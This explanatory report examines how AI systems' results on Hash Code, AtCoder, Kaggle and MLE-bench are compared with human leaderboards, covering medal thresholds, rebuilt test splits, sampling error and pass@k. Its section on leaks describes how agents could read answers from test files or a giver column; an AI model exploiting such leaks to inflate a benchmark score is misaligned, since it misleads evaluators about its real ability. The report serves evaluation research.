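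Another file contained 15,000 books held by exactly two libraries and 63,600 held by exactly three. The ratio of the second count to the first, 4.24, suggested that the file was a disguised version of 3SAT, a logic problem that is hardest near that ratio. After two to three hours, a solver found an answer that covered 99.75% of the books. The tester said their total of 27.2 million points was one of the top two scores, but they had more time than the four hours contestants were given.

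Extra time also helped ordinary teams. flabbet (2020) reports in *hashcode_2020_qualification* that a team of two scored 15.3 million points during the round and came 5,414th. After Google reopened the judging system, flabbet raised the score to 23 million.

A late entrant can therefore spend unlimited time searching for answers to the exact files that decided the contest. Hash Code has no hidden cases, so the best score found is the final score. That score is valid for those files but provides little evidence of how the same program would do on new ones.

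### What people wrote and what FunSearch wrote

Fawzi and Romera Paredes, of Google DeepMind, introduced FunSearch in 2023 as a way to make discoveries in mathematics (Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023), in *FunSearch*). Veličković and colleagues used it for Hash Code as follows:

1. People wrote a skeleton of usually about 200 lines. It read the input file, built an answer step by step with a greedy method, and calculated the answer's score.
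2. At each step, the greedy method took the option that a scoring function rated highest. People supplied only a simple scoring function. In one skeleton for the 2022 round, about assigning people to projects, it rated every option 1 and so expressed no preference.
3. FunSearch showed some of the best scoring functions so far to a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and asked for a better one. It tested each new function inside the skeleton and used the contest score to decide which functions to build on. Several separate populations of functions evolved side by side, so that the search didn't settle on one idea too early.
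4. Where it seemed useful, people studied the results and improved the skeleton.

They treated each input file as a separate problem, sometimes with its own skeleton. For the 2020 file that resembled 3SAT, they added a local search, which improves a finished answer through small changes. A program could run for up to 30 minutes.

### Placements by year

The table combines the placements with registration figures from *Hash Code* (2024), a history of the contest by its co-creator.

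| Year | Problem | People registered | Place of the best entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Optimize a Data Center | 1,538 | 1st |
| 2016 | Delivery | 17,307 | Top 1% |
| 2017 | Streaming videos | 26,420 | Top 1% |
| 2018 | Self-driving rides | 37,778 | 1st |
| 2019 | Photo slideshow | 70,865 | Top 1% |
| 2020 | Book scanning | 111,955 | 1st |
| 2021 | Traffic signaling | 128,410 | 1st |
| 2022 | Mentorship and Teamwork | – | 1st |

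The field includes only teams with results, so it is far smaller than the number of people who registered. Before 2019, fewer than 5,000 teams had results each year. Even if every team had four members, at least 47% of the people who registered in 2018 are missing from that year's leaderboard. The top 1% was also harder to reach in the early years, when it included fewer than 50 teams. In every round, the best AI-assisted entry would have qualified for the finals, which took roughly the top 50 teams.

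During the 2015 contest, Google's judging system broke down under the load, so teams had to send their answers through an online form, and the organizers scored them the next day. This was an unusual handicap compared with FunSearch, which had an exact score for every program it tried. The handicap would have been smaller for teams that had written their own scoring program.

### Two hours of search

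Veličković and colleagues also estimated how the method would have done during a contest, assuming that a team spent two hours writing the skeleton and left two hours for FunSearch. With that limit, the entries would still have reached the finals in six of the eight rounds. In 2015, the skeleton alone scored 348 points. Two hours of search raised this to 405, enough for second place, and further search raised it to 413, which beat the human winner.

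Two hours may not be enough to write the skeleton in some years. *Google Hashcode 2016* (2016) describes a team of two that spent about an hour getting its program to read the input files and finished its first complete version ten minutes after the deadline. Veličković and colleagues also needed their longest skeleton, at 415 lines, for that round. A team of four strong programmers would be faster, but the researchers did not time themselves or anyone else.

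The two-hour limit also doesn't restrict computing power. FunSearch tested an average of 10,500 programs per skeleton in that time. If each program took one minute to run, that would take about 88 processors running for the full two hours, whereas Hash Code teams used their own computers. Veličković and colleagues do not state what hardware they used.

The 45 teams in the 2020 finals made 2,141 submissions in four hours, or about 48 each, according to Tinsane (2020). The best teams wrote their own scoring programs, which let them try many more answers than they submitted, but few could have matched FunSearch's rate.

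### How much of the rank belongs to the people

None of the skeletons would have reached the top 1% or the finals with its simple scoring function. Their starting ranks ranged from below the 20th percentile of teams in 2018 to above the 90th in 2022. These ranks don't necessarily mean that FunSearch contributed more than people in 2018 and less in 2022.

Percentiles are a poor way to divide the credit, however, because they also depend on how the other teams scored. A score equal to 60% of the winner's would have been below the 30th percentile in 2018 but was enough for the 90th in 2022. By 2022 the contest had attracted many more teams with low scores, so any working program ranked above a larger share of teams.

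On the 2015 contest, the skeleton alone earned 84% of the final entry's points, but it would have missed the finals, while the final entry would have come first.

The comparison before and after FunSearch also lacks a human baseline. People deliberately left the scoring function simple, so the gain measures how much FunSearch improved on a placeholder. In a real contest, a team would have spent the remaining two hours writing a better function by hand. Veličković and colleagues say they clearly could not have beaten the top teams without AI. This is plausible, but they could have written the functions themselves to measure how close they would have come.

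Some of the credit can't be divided between the researchers and FunSearch. The researchers' starting scores include improvements they made to the skeletons along the way, some of which they found with the help of studying what FunSearch had produced.

The ranks therefore support the claim that experienced programmers using FunSearch produced better answers than almost every team had in four hours. They don't show that Gemini 1.5 Flash alone was in the top 1%. Hash Code's co-creator, writing in a newsletter also called *Hash Code*, described the result as an example of collaboration between people and AI. The co-creator answered "Kind of. Not quite." to the question of whether it was a "Deep Blue moment", a reference to the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov.

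### Reading a leaderboard of teams

Each entry on Hash Code's leaderboard represents up to 16 hours of human work, compared with four for a short AtCoder contest. If a model working alone finished ahead of a Hash Code team, it would have beaten the members' combined effort, which is harder than beating any one of them.

How much harder a team is to beat than an individual depends on how the team worked. Suppose four equally skilled people each write their own solution and submit the best one. A fifth person of the same skill would have a one-in-five chance of beating them, by the reasoning Liu and colleagues apply to repeated attempts, as if the team were about 240 Elo points stronger. Teams could also divide the input files, which would give each member more time per file.

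Many copies of a model are harder to compare with a team. The four-person limit restricts how much work a human team can do, but a developer can run four copies of a model or four thousand, and the result still counts as one entry on the leaderboard. ALE-Agent, for example, sent its model 30 requests at once. Counting each copy as a team member would not help much, since one fast copy can do the work of several slow ones. The number of programs tried and the computing power used are more informative than the number of copies.

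In Kaggle's Optiver competition, teams that merged gained members but got no more submissions than any other team. Copies of an AI model could be treated the same way, with all of them sharing one team's submissions. This limit matters on Kaggle because entrants can't see the test answers, but it would have made almost no difference in Hash Code, where any team could calculate its exact score without submitting anything.

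When people and a model produce a solution together, the placement belongs to the whole group. Hash Code's rules allowed outside software, so a team could have used FunSearch, but teams were limited to four members and the paper has seven authors. Kaggle also ranks a team as a whole, both on the leaderboard and for medals, so a medal won by three people and a model does not measure the model or any one of the people individually.

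### A test on AtCoder

Gemini 1.5 Flash may have been trained on old Hash Code solutions. Veličković and colleagues doubt that it simply reproduced them, because FunSearch gave it only the skeleton and earlier scoring functions, without the problem statement. Most of the best functions also took a chain of at least 10 to 30 improvements.

They also tried the method on AHC039, the fishing contest, which took place too soon before they published for the model to have learned people's solutions. They estimated that their program would have placed between 9th and 17th. This estimate is less certain than the Hash Code placements because they generated the test cases themselves.

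This result is strong but below the first places in Hash Code. Hidden inputs and a two-second limit may explain part of the difference, though one contest with a different field of contestants isn't enough to confirm that. Later AI systems, including ALE-Agent and Yuksekgonul and colleagues' system, placed higher on AHC039 with less human help.

### Later work on fixed inputs

Much older methods can also beat the scores from past Hash Code rounds. In *Traffic Signal Optimization*, Ruda (2025) revisited the 2021 problem, in which teams set a city's traffic lights so that cars reach their destinations sooner. Ruda wrote a fast simulator and searched with simulated annealing, without a language model, testing 450,000 settings per run.

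On two of the five main input files, the average score over ten runs beat the best previously known score. Each run on one of those files took only about seven minutes. Contestants had mostly neglected both files because others offered more points, so the old records may have been relatively weak. Still, the result shows that a late entrant with a good simulator and enough time can set a new record without AI.

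FunSearch beat Ruda on another file, "Forever jammed", by 1,465,888 points to 1,443,333, but both scores were below the highest known score of 1,480,489. So FunSearch ranked first in the 2021 round without finding the best known answer to every file.

By late 2026, AI agents could write complete programs for problems of this kind, without a skeleton written by people. In *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances* (2026), such programs found better schedules for public scheduling problems than the best published ones. The researchers then ran one of the programs, unchanged, on related inputs, and it improved the best published results for all ten problems in that family. This is evidence, which the Hash Code placements cannot provide, that the program had not merely adapted to one file. The researchers caution that their choice of problems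 may have favored the agents' approach.

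## MLE-bench: awarding Kaggle medals after the fact

Kaggle competitions are harder to re-enter than Hash Code rounds because the host often keeps the test answers secret after the deadline. MLE-bench, which OpenAI published in 2024, avoids this problem by grading AI agents locally. Each agent receives the description and data of a finished competition, so all MLE-bench results are retrospective entries. The agent trains a model and produces a file of predictions. The benchmark's software scores the file, finds where that score would have ranked on the old leaderboard, and applies Kaggle's medal rules to the rank.

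### From competition to medal

Chan and colleagues started with 5,673 completed competitions. They left out community competitions, whose quality is less reliable, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. They kept 75 for the benchmark and another seven for developing agents. At least two machine-learning engineers checked each one. To qualify, a competition had to call for skills that such engineers use today, have a clear description and use a metric that OpenAI could compute itself.

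The engineers estimated that 22 of the competitions would take an experienced person under two hours, 38 would take two to ten hours, and 15 would take more than ten.

In the main experiments, an agent had up to 24 hours per competition. It had to make its predictions with a model it had trained, and it was not allowed to write down answers from memory or look up other people's solutions. Where Kaggle had never released the test answers, Chan and colleagues made a new test set from part of the public training data.

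Chan and colleagues took snapshots of the private leaderboards between May and August 2024 and used them as the human ranking. They preferred the private leaderboards because some teams had overfitted to the public ones. MLE-bench uses Kaggle's own medal thresholds, which depend on the number of teams in a competition.

| Teams | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 99 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
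| 100–249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 places |
| 250–999 | Top 100 places | Top 50 places | Top 10 places, plus one for every 500 teams |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 places, plus one for every 500 teams |

In a competition with 1,200 teams, the top 12 win gold, teams ranked 13th to 60th win silver, and teams ranked 61st to 120th win bronze. If 58 teams beat an agent's score, the agent ranks 59th and gets a silver medal. If 60 teams beat it, it gets bronze. In a competition with only 50 teams, the top 5 win gold, and no team below 20th place wins a medal.

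### Medals in small and large fields

Chan and colleagues do not report testing whether a given medal reflects a similar achievement in every competition. The medal cutoffs suggest that it does only roughly. Fifth place among 50 teams and 120th among 1,200 are both in the top 10%, but fifth place earns gold and 120th only just earns bronze. A team that finishes 30% of the way down the ranking wins bronze in a competition with up to about 330 teams, but no medal in a larger one.

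These medals could still represent equal achievements if larger competitions had weaker fields. If every competition attracted the same number of serious teams and the popular ones only added casual entrants, a fixed cutoff such as the top 100 would be fair. A fixed percentage would be fair if popular competitions attracted the same mix of strong and weak teams as small ones. Kaggle sets its bronze and silver thresholds as percentages for small and large competitions but as fixed numbers for medium-sized ones, so neither assumption justifies all of them. As a competition grows from 250 to 999 teams, the share of teams that win a medal falls from 40% to 10%.

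The thresholds do prevent the worst distortions. *How AI agents helped me win a Kaggle silver medal* describes how Lukyanenko's team earned silver by placing 93rd of more than 6,000, in the top 1.6%. In a field of 240, 93rd place would be in the top 39% and earn bronze.

An AI system's medal rate depends partly on how many teams entered the competitions in the benchmark. The same is true of the later benchmark for data-science agents in *DSGym* (2026), which uses the same thresholds.

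### The first results

Chan and colleagues tested four language models with AIDE, a scaffold built for Kaggle competitions. AIDE arranges complete solutions in a tree and repeatedly prompts the model to repair or improve an earlier one, until 24 hours have passed or the tree contains 500 solutions. They also tested GPT-4o with two general-purpose scaffolds, OpenHands and MLAB.

| Model and scaffold | Valid submission | Above the median team | Gold | Any medal |
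|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, AIDE | 82.8% | 29.4% | 9.4% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o, AIDE | 54.9% | 14.4% | 5.0% | 8.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AIDE | 51.1% | 12.9% | 4.4% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, AIDE | 27.3% | 6.7% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o, OpenHands | 52.0% | 7.1% | 2.7% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o, MLAB | 44.3% | 1.9% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

The percentages are shares of all attempts. The best combination, OpenAI's o1-preview with AIDE, won a medal in 16.9% of them. Newer agents have long since passed these scores.

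The choice of scaffold made a large difference. GPT-4o won about ten times as many medals with AIDE as with MLAB, probably partly because OpenHands and MLAB often stopped early, sometimes within minutes, even though they were instructed to use the full 24 hours.

Kaggle's thresholds award medals to between 10% and 40% of the teams in a competition, so a team drawn at random from each of the 75 leaderboards would win medals in 10% to 40% of the competitions. At 16.9%, o1-preview's medal rate is near the lower end of that range. A randomly drawn team would beat the median about half the time, compared with 29.4% for o1-preview. Part of that shortfall came from the 17% of attempts that produced no valid submission.

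More than half of o1-preview's medals were gold. Among people, gold makes up only 10% of the medals in a field of 1,200 and 25% in a field of 50. The agent tended either to beat nearly everyone or to win nothing. This fits Chan and colleagues' observation that agents did well when a well-known approach was enough, but struggled to find bugs and recover from mistakes. Tools that the original contestants didn't have may also have made some of the older competitions easy.

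Results also depend heavily on which competitions researchers choose. Weco AI had reported that its agent AIDE beat more than half of human competitors on a different set of Kaggle competitions. Chan and colleagues found that the best models available at the time beat the median team in only about 10% of MLE-bench competitions. They take this as evidence that their selection is harder.

### One attempt and eight attempts

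With eight attempts at each competition, o1-preview won at least one medal in 34.1% of them, twice its rate for single attempts. Chan and colleagues calculated this from 16 attempts per competition, using a standard measure called pass@k. If c of the n attempts at a competition won a medal, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, include no medal. The benchmark's score is the average over all competitions.

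If only one of 16 attempts at a competition won a medal, one draw has a 1/16 (about 6%) chance of picking that attempt, and eight draws have an 8/16 (50%) chance. If all 16 attempts won, the competition counts as 100% in both cases.

If o1-preview had had an independent 16.9% chance of a medal in every competition, it would have won at least one medal in 77% of them with eight attempts at each. The actual figure was less than half that, so the agent must have won medals repeatedly in some competitions and almost never in most others.

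Pass@8 counts a competition as a success if any of an agent's eight final entries would have won a medal. This isn't comparable with a person's final result, because a Kaggle team must choose its final entries before it knows any private scores. Pass@8 measures how an agent would do if it always chose the best of its eight entries.

In slides for a 2025 conference, Chan and colleagues defend the measure by pointing out that when a task has an automatic score, people can run many attempts and pick the best. This is true of AtCoder's fishing contest and Hash Code, where entrants can generate realistic test cases or already have the final ones. On Kaggle, entrants have to choose using validation data, meaning training examples they set aside to test their own models, and these can be misleading. When Chan and colleagues graded the solution AIDE had chosen as its best every hour during a longer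 run, the number of medals sometimes fell because AIDE had replaced a medal-winning solution with a worse one. Someone who had to pick one of o1-preview's eight entries for each competition would probably have won medals in between 16.9% and 34.1% of them.

Extra attempts can also make up for a weaker model. With six attempts, GPT-4o won a medal in 17.0% of the competitions, about the same as o1-preview with one attempt. One attempt at each of the 75 competitions can take 1,800 hours on a graphics processor (GPU), so eight attempts at each can take 14,400.

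### Time, hardware and feedback

Lukyanenko's competition lasted three months, whereas the agents had 24 hours. To test whether more time would help, Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 hours per competition and let AIDE produce up to 5,000 solutions. The medal rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8%. Many of the medals came in the first couple of hours, and the rest accumulated slowly.

More time therefore helped GPT-4o, but not enough to change its standing against people. A model that learns better from failed experiments might gain more from the same extra time. The engineers' estimates also suggest that 24 hours was enough for a sensible solution to most of the problems, though such a solution may fall well short of a medal.

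The standard machine had one Nvidia A10 GPU with 24 GB of memory. People's hardware varied, so some had much less computing power than the agents and others much more. Chan and colleagues repeated the GPT-4o experiment with different hardware:

| Hardware | Attempts that won a medal |
|---|---|
| No GPU | 9.1% ± 1.0 |
| One A10 | 8.7% ± 0.5 |
| Two A10s | 10.2% ± 2.0 |

The differences are within the range of random error. Chan and colleagues read several logs from the runs with two GPUs and found no attempt to use the second one. The experiment is good evidence that hardware did not limit GPT-4o, but it only weakly supports the claim that hardware doesn't matter in general. An agent able to train large image models could gain much more from a second GPU. The agents also planned poorly around the hardware they had. Some ran commands that overloaded the machine's memory or disk, which ended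 their runs early.

Chan and colleagues tested two of the three differences, but not feedback. An MLE-bench agent can use a local server to check its file's format as often as it likes, but unlike a Kaggle team it never receives a score. Without a score, it has no outside check on its validation results and can't see how far ahead the other teams are. Agents probably win fewer medals as a result, but they also avoid tuning their models to the public data, as many teams did in the M5 forecasting competition.

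Chan and colleagues acknowledge in their slides that comparisons with human baselines are "not apples-to-apples".

### Seven gold medals and the Grandmaster title

Kaggle's highest title, Grandmaster, requires five gold medals. Chan and colleagues point out that o1-preview averaged seven across the 75 competitions. They add that not all of these competitions awarded medals, that MLE-bench uses slightly different data and grading, and that the agents often used newer technology than the original contestants.

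The title also depends only on successes, much as AtCoder's rating gives little weight to bad results. An entrant in 75 competitions needs gold in only 6.7% of them to collect five. A person who spends weeks on each would need years to enter that many, while an agent can attempt them all at once. o1-preview's seven golds per run through the benchmark came with about 53 results no better than the median team's.

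Medal rates allow a fairer comparison, but figures for people are scarce. *The ASHRAE Great Energy Predictor III competition* (2020) reports medal rates for a large Kaggle competition to predict the energy use of buildings. About a third of the 29 Grandmasters who took part won a medal, compared with about 10% of people with the two lowest titles, Novice and Contributor. The 16.9% for o1-preview falls between these rates. But 29 people in one competition are a small sample, and any MLE-bench competitions with fewer teams award medals to a larger share of them.

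To show how demanding a perfect score on MLE-bench would be, Chan and colleagues also note that only nine people had won medals in 75 or more Kaggle competitions as of October 2024. A perfect score would be a stricter standard, because it would require a medal in every one of 75 competitions that somebody else had chosen. The nine people chose which competitions to enter and could fail in some without penalty. However, the nine won their medals live, against rivals with the same tools. On MLE-bench, o1-preview won about 13 medals per run.

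*When Agents Train Algorithms*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, objects that the agents' medal rates aren't comparable with people's. Kaggle awards medals only in certain types of competition, whereas MLE-bench awards them in all 75, and Chan and colleagues gave no separate rate for the competitions where people could win one. This matters because people working toward a Kaggle title have less reason to enter a competition without medals, or to try hard in it, so the field may be weaker.

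Few Kaggle competitions count toward a title. Yao found that 460 of the 11,930 competitions in Kaggle's public archive were eligible for medals. The proportion must be much higher in MLE-bench, which excludes community competitions, but a separate medal rate for the eligible competitions would still have been useful.

### Agent K and the Grandmaster claim

In *Large Language Models Orchestrating Structured Reasoning Achieve Kaggle Grandmaster Level* (2024), Grosnit, Maraval and colleagues at Huawei and two universities claimed Grandmaster level for their own system, Agent K. It is built on Qwen-2.5 72B, an open-weight language model. Given only a competition's web address, Agent K downloads and prepares the data, trains and tunes models, and submits its predictions to Kaggle.

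Agent K's evaluation was in one respect a better test than MLE-bench, because Kaggle itself scored the predictions using the original hidden data. Agent K also received public scores, as human contestants do, and used them to choose its final submissions. Where a private leaderboard was available, the private scores then determined its rank.

The choice of competitions was weaker. Grosnit and colleagues applied Kaggle's medal thresholds to Agent K's results in 65 competitions, including ones for which Kaggle awards no medals. This gave the equivalent of six gold, three silver and seven bronze medals. Since five golds are enough for the title, they concluded that Agent K had reached Grandmaster level. The golds came from these competitions:

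| Competition | Teams | Places that earn gold |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis on movie reviews | 860 | 11 |
| Playground Series, season 3, episode 9 | 765 | 11 |
| Playground Series, season 3, episode 15 | 693 | 11 |
| World Championship 2023, embryo classification | 111 | 10 |
| Sign-language image classification | 41 | 4 |
| SBU AI final project | 37 | 3 or 4 |

Three of Agent K's six golds came from fields of 111 teams or fewer, where finishing in about the top tenth is enough for gold. Without those three, it would have been two short of the five it needed. All six also appear to have come from community or playground competitions, which don't count toward Kaggle titles, so a person with the same placements would have had no official gold medals. DeepLearning.AI's objection to MLE-bench therefore applies even more strongly to Agent K, because its claim to the title depends entirely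 on such medals.

Grosnit and colleagues explain that they wrote of a Grandmaster "level" because the medals came from several types of competition. They awarded extra medals to people by the same rule, then compared Agent K with 5,856 people who had each entered at least three of the same competitions. In the competitions they shared, Agent K won gold at a higher rate than 14% of these people and at a lower rate than 6%. It tied with the other 80%, presumably in most cases because neither had won any gold. Using the same rule for Agent K and people makes the count fair, but it doesn't account for how much effort people put into a competition that offered them no medal.

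In the same paper, Grosnit and colleagues also rated Agent K and the 5,856 people using Elo-MMR, a system for contests with many entrants, and the result was much less flattering. Agent K scored 1542, in the top 38%, which they describe as comparable to Kaggle's Expert title, two levels below Grandmaster. The two estimates differ because Elo-MMR takes account of poor results, and Agent K finished below the 20th percentile in 11 competitions. Even this estimate may be generous, since the 65 competitions include only those in which the agent produced a submission. MLE-bench counts an attempt without a valid submission as a failure.

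Grosnit and colleagues note that 1542 is still within the middle half of Grandmasters' scores in their sample. This supports the title less than it seems to. If a score in the top 38% is ordinary for a Grandmaster in these competitions, many Grandmasters probably entered them casually, and the score doesn't separate Grandmasters well from everyone else.

A later version of Agent K did better, but its developers made a more cautious claim, now comparing it mainly with Kaggle Masters, the title below Grandmaster. On 81 competitions it won the equivalent of nine gold, eight silver and twelve bronze medals. This time the developers reported separately on competitions in which Kaggle actually awards medals. The agent's placements in those were worth four golds and four silvers, one gold short of the Grandmaster requirement. Its Elo-MMR score rose to 1694, in the top 18% of 7,311 people and slightly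 above the median for Masters.

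## MLE-bench: rebuilding the hidden test sets

In most of MLE-bench's 75 competitions, the agent and the people on the old leaderboard made predictions for different examples, because Chan and colleagues had to make new test sets from the public training data. The full version of ALE-Bench avoids this problem by using AtCoder's original cases.

### Making and checking a new test set

Chan and colleagues usually set aside 10% of the original training data as a new test set, hid its answers and gave the agent the other 90% for training. They made exceptions where 10% would be unsuitable. A competition on New York taxi fares had 55 million training examples but only 9,914 test examples, so they set aside 9,914.

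MLE-bench could use the original test answers in only four competitions: two by Jigsaw on toxic comments, one on insults and one on labeling sounds. In the first Jigsaw competition, the agent classifies the same 153,164 comments as the human contestants did, so its score is directly comparable with theirs. The other 71 competitions have rebuilt splits.

Chan and colleagues selected competitions whose training and test data came from the same distribution, so that part of the training data could replace the original test set. They then checked that the sample submission, a file that shows entrants the required format, scored about the same on the new test set as on the original. They also report that sample and "gold" submissions gave results consistent with the human leaderboard.

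A sample submission can reveal an error in the grading code or a change in the mix of answers, but not whether the new test is easier for a trained model, because the sample's predictions are often placeholders. In a competition on the magnetic interaction between atoms, for example, the sample predicts 0 for every pair. Gold submissions would be a better check if they came from medal-winning solutions retrained on the new data, but Chan and colleagues don't define "gold submissions" or give their scores. If the term means the correct answers, scoring them tests only the grading code.

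A stronger test would be to retrain many old human solutions, both good and mediocre, on the reduced training data and see whether they kept their leaderboard ranks. No published study appears to have done this for MLE-bench.

### What a new split can change

| Competition | Original training data | Original test data | New test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| H&M fashion purchases | 733 days | The next 7 days | The last 7 of the 733 days |
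| Lung fibrosis | 176 patients | About 170 patients | 10% of the 176 patients |
| Kidney images | 8 images | About 10 images | 3 images |
| Spoken commands | 64,727 recordings | 158,539 recordings | 10% of the 64,727 recordings |
| Right whale calls | 4 days of recordings | 3 days | 2 of the 4 days |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 3,662 images | 1,928 images | 366 images |

The agent always has less training data than the human contestants had, which puts it at a disadvantage. Losing 10% probably matters little, but in the whale competition the agent has half as much, and in the kidney competition it has five images instead of eight.

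A smaller test set makes the score less certain. The fibrosis test now covers about 18 patients instead of 170, so its random error is roughly three times as large. If the kidney score is an average over the images, one unusual image determines a third of it.

A new split can also make the test easier by mixing examples that the original host had kept apart. Many competitions ask for predictions about a later week, a new patient or a new speaker. If the new test set were a random 10% of the rows, the training data would include other records from the same week, patient or speaker, and a model could score well by recognizing them.

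Chan and colleagues avoided this in several competitions. For H&M, where entrants predict what customers will buy next, they used the final seven days as the test set, so the agent still has to predict the future. But this is a different week from the one people predicted, and it may be easier or harder. In the fibrosis competition, they kept all of a patient's records on the same side of the split. For scans of the digestive tract, they copied a more complicated split, in which some patients appear only in the test set and others have their early scans in the training data and later ones in the test set.

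The split for spoken commands has two flaws. OpenAI, which maintains the benchmark, acknowledges that the same speakers can appear in the training and test data. The test set also contains a much wider range of labels than it should. The first flaw probably makes the task easier and the second may make it harder, so it's unclear whether agents' scores are too high or too low.

### Sampling error near the medal thresholds

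Even a perfectly designed split involves luck, because some random selections contain more hard examples than others. If a model is right on a share p of all possible cases, its accuracy on n randomly chosen cases has a standard error of

√(p × (1 − p) / n).

Suppose a model for the diabetic-retinopathy task has a true accuracy of 80%. On the 366 images in the rebuilt test set, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 366), or 2.1 percentage points, so the measured accuracy could easily fall anywhere from 76% to 84%. On the original 1,928 test images, the standard error would be 0.9 points.

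The comparison with people is less reliable than these two figures suggest. When everyone makes predictions for the same images, a hard selection lowers all the scores and the ranking changes little. If two models are equally accurate and exactly one of them is right on 4% of the images, the standard error of the difference between their scores on the 1,928 images is √(0.04 / 1,928), or about 0.5 percentage points. If one model is scored on the 366 new images and the other on the 1,928 old ones, differences in image difficulty no longer cancel out, and the standard error is 2.3 points, five times as large.

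Scores from a real competition show this shared luck. *Report-Derived Labels, an Image Teacher and the Gap to Expert Labels* (2026) lists one entrant's submissions to a knee-scan competition. Five of them, with private scores from 0.867 to 0.940, all scored 0.015 or 0.016 lower on the private test data than on the public. A shift like this hardly affects a ranking in which everyone has the same test data, but it would badly distort a comparison between one entrant's public score and everyone else's private scores.

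*The Ladder* (2015) found a similar but smaller shift among the 50 best submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality, and attributed it to the public data having more hard examples by chance. The best submissions tended to make mistakes on the same photos, so their scores moved together.

Medal thresholds can be much closer together than these errors. In a competition on grading student essays, which is part of MLE-bench, 2,708 teams took part. Kulibaba, Pakhomov and colleagues (2025), in *KompeteAI*, list the scores needed for each medal:

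| Medal | Last place that earns it | Score needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | 15th | 0.83583 |
| Silver | 135th | 0.83518 |
| Bronze | 270th | 0.83471 |

The scores for 15th place, the gold cutoff, and 270th place, the bronze cutoff, differ by only 0.00112. The score is a weighted kappa, which measures agreement with human graders and behaves much like a correlation coefficient. The standard error of a correlation r is roughly (1 − r²) / √n, where n is the number of essays. MLE-bench's new test set has about 1,731 essays, so the standard error is about 0.007, more than six times the gap between bronze and gold.

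With that much sampling error, a program whose true score is exactly at the bronze threshold has a 50% chance of no medal, a 44% chance of gold and a 6% chance of silver or bronze. This could help explain why more than half of o1-preview's medals on MLE-bench were gold.

Running an agent again doesn't remove this error, because every run uses the same test set. The margins that Chan and colleagues report, such as 16.9% ± 1.1 for o1-preview, reflect differences between runs but not the chance effects of the split. Those effects matter less when comparing agents with each other, since all the agents are scored on the same split. Chan and colleagues expect scores to be comparable with people's "especially on average", and random errors should partly cancel over 75 competitions, but errors that usually favor the agent would not.

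*MLE-World* (2026) uses the percentage of human entries beaten as its main measure, partly because medals are all or nothing. Of its 17 MLE-bench tasks, 12 never produced a gold medal, and a single task with only 50 teams produced more than half of all the golds. A percentile gives credit for progress below the medal thresholds, and it has no cutoff at which a tiny change in score earns a medal. The percentile is still sensitive to sampling error where many teams have nearly the same score.

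### Crowded leaderboards

OpenAI names three competitions in which the top score is barely above the median: the first Jigsaw competition and two practice competitions from Kaggle's Tabular Playground series. In the December 2021 playground competition, bronze and silver both required 0.95658 and gold required 0.9566. If this score is treated as the share of correct answers, the standard error on the new 400,000-example test set is about 0.0003, or 16 times the difference between bronze and gold. No practical test set would be large enough to separate the medals reliably.

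The Jigsaw competition has its original test data, so the split adds no error there. Its medal thresholds are still close together, at 0.98639 for bronze and 0.98740 for gold among 4,539 teams. A late entrant with a slightly better language model could pass hundreds of teams without doing anything very different.

The medal thresholds are even more extreme in a competition on finding cacti in aerial photographs, which OpenAI does not include among the three. Gold, silver and bronze all required a score of 1, the maximum. At least 122 of the 1,221 teams must have reached it, so an agent gets gold if it makes no ranking errors and may get no medal if it makes a few.

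### Leaks and other defects

OpenAI lists known issues in 11 of the 75 competitions, including the three with crowded leaderboards and the one on spoken commands. In four others, the agent can find the answers in the data:

- Gesture recognition: the test files contain the correct labels.
- Smartphone location: log files supplied with the test data make a perfect score trivial.
- Kidney images: a data file supplied for each test image makes a nearly perfect score trivial.
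- Pizza requests: entrants predict whether someone asking for a free pizza online received one, but one column can contain the name of the person who gave it.

Such leaks are easy to introduce when rebuilding a test set from training data, because training examples often include extra files or columns that help entrants learn. These have to be removed when the examples become test questions.

An agent has to open the right file to exploit the first three leaks. It can exploit the pizza leak without looking for it, because a model trained on every available column will probably learn that requests with a named giver succeeded. OpenAI recommends dropping that competition. If an agent would otherwise have won no medals in the four affected competitions, the leaks could raise its medal rate by 5.3 percentage points.

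The other three issues are more ordinary. The atom competition lacks the structures of the test molecules, the sample submission for a medical catheter competition is missing columns, and the checksums used to verify that a neutrino competition's files are intact don't match.

These defects were easy to miss. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), a review of several benchmarks, concluded that agents in MLE-bench could not access the answers and that its evaluation had no significant flaws. That may be true of the grading software, but finding the leaks requires inspecting each competition's data.

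OpenAI postponed the fixes because developers had already submitted results to the public leaderboard, and correcting a test set would make new results incomparable with old ones. It planned to release all the fixes together as version 2 and to mark each leaderboard result with the benchmark version used. It asked developers to keep counting the defective competitions until then.

This keeps agents' results comparable with one another, but leaves the known errors in every comparison with people. Version 2 was due to appear in OpenAI's *Frontier Evals* repository, which in late 2025 contained only two other benchmarks. In April 2026, OpenAI still described version 2 as upcoming. In *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)*, warlockee (2026) reported that OpenAI also paused submissions to the leaderboard that month. The same developer reported another defect in the grader for the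 taxi-fare competition, which apparently reverses the scores.

### Submitting to Kaggle instead

Many Kaggle competitions still accept submissions after the deadline and score them on the original hidden data, although late submissions don't count as entries. A researcher can therefore rank an agent against the old leaderboard without knowing the test answers or building a new test set.

Kulibaba and colleagues used this to check MLE-bench on 15 of its easier competitions that were still open to late submissions and had less than 1 GB of data. They ran six combinations of agent and language model once each, and compared the medals earned under MLE-bench's grading with those earned under Kaggle's. The table converts their percentages into numbers of competitions.

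| Agent and model | Medals on MLE-bench | Medals on Kaggle | Medals on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE, o1-preview | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| RD-Agent, o1-preview | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| AIDE, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| RD-Agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
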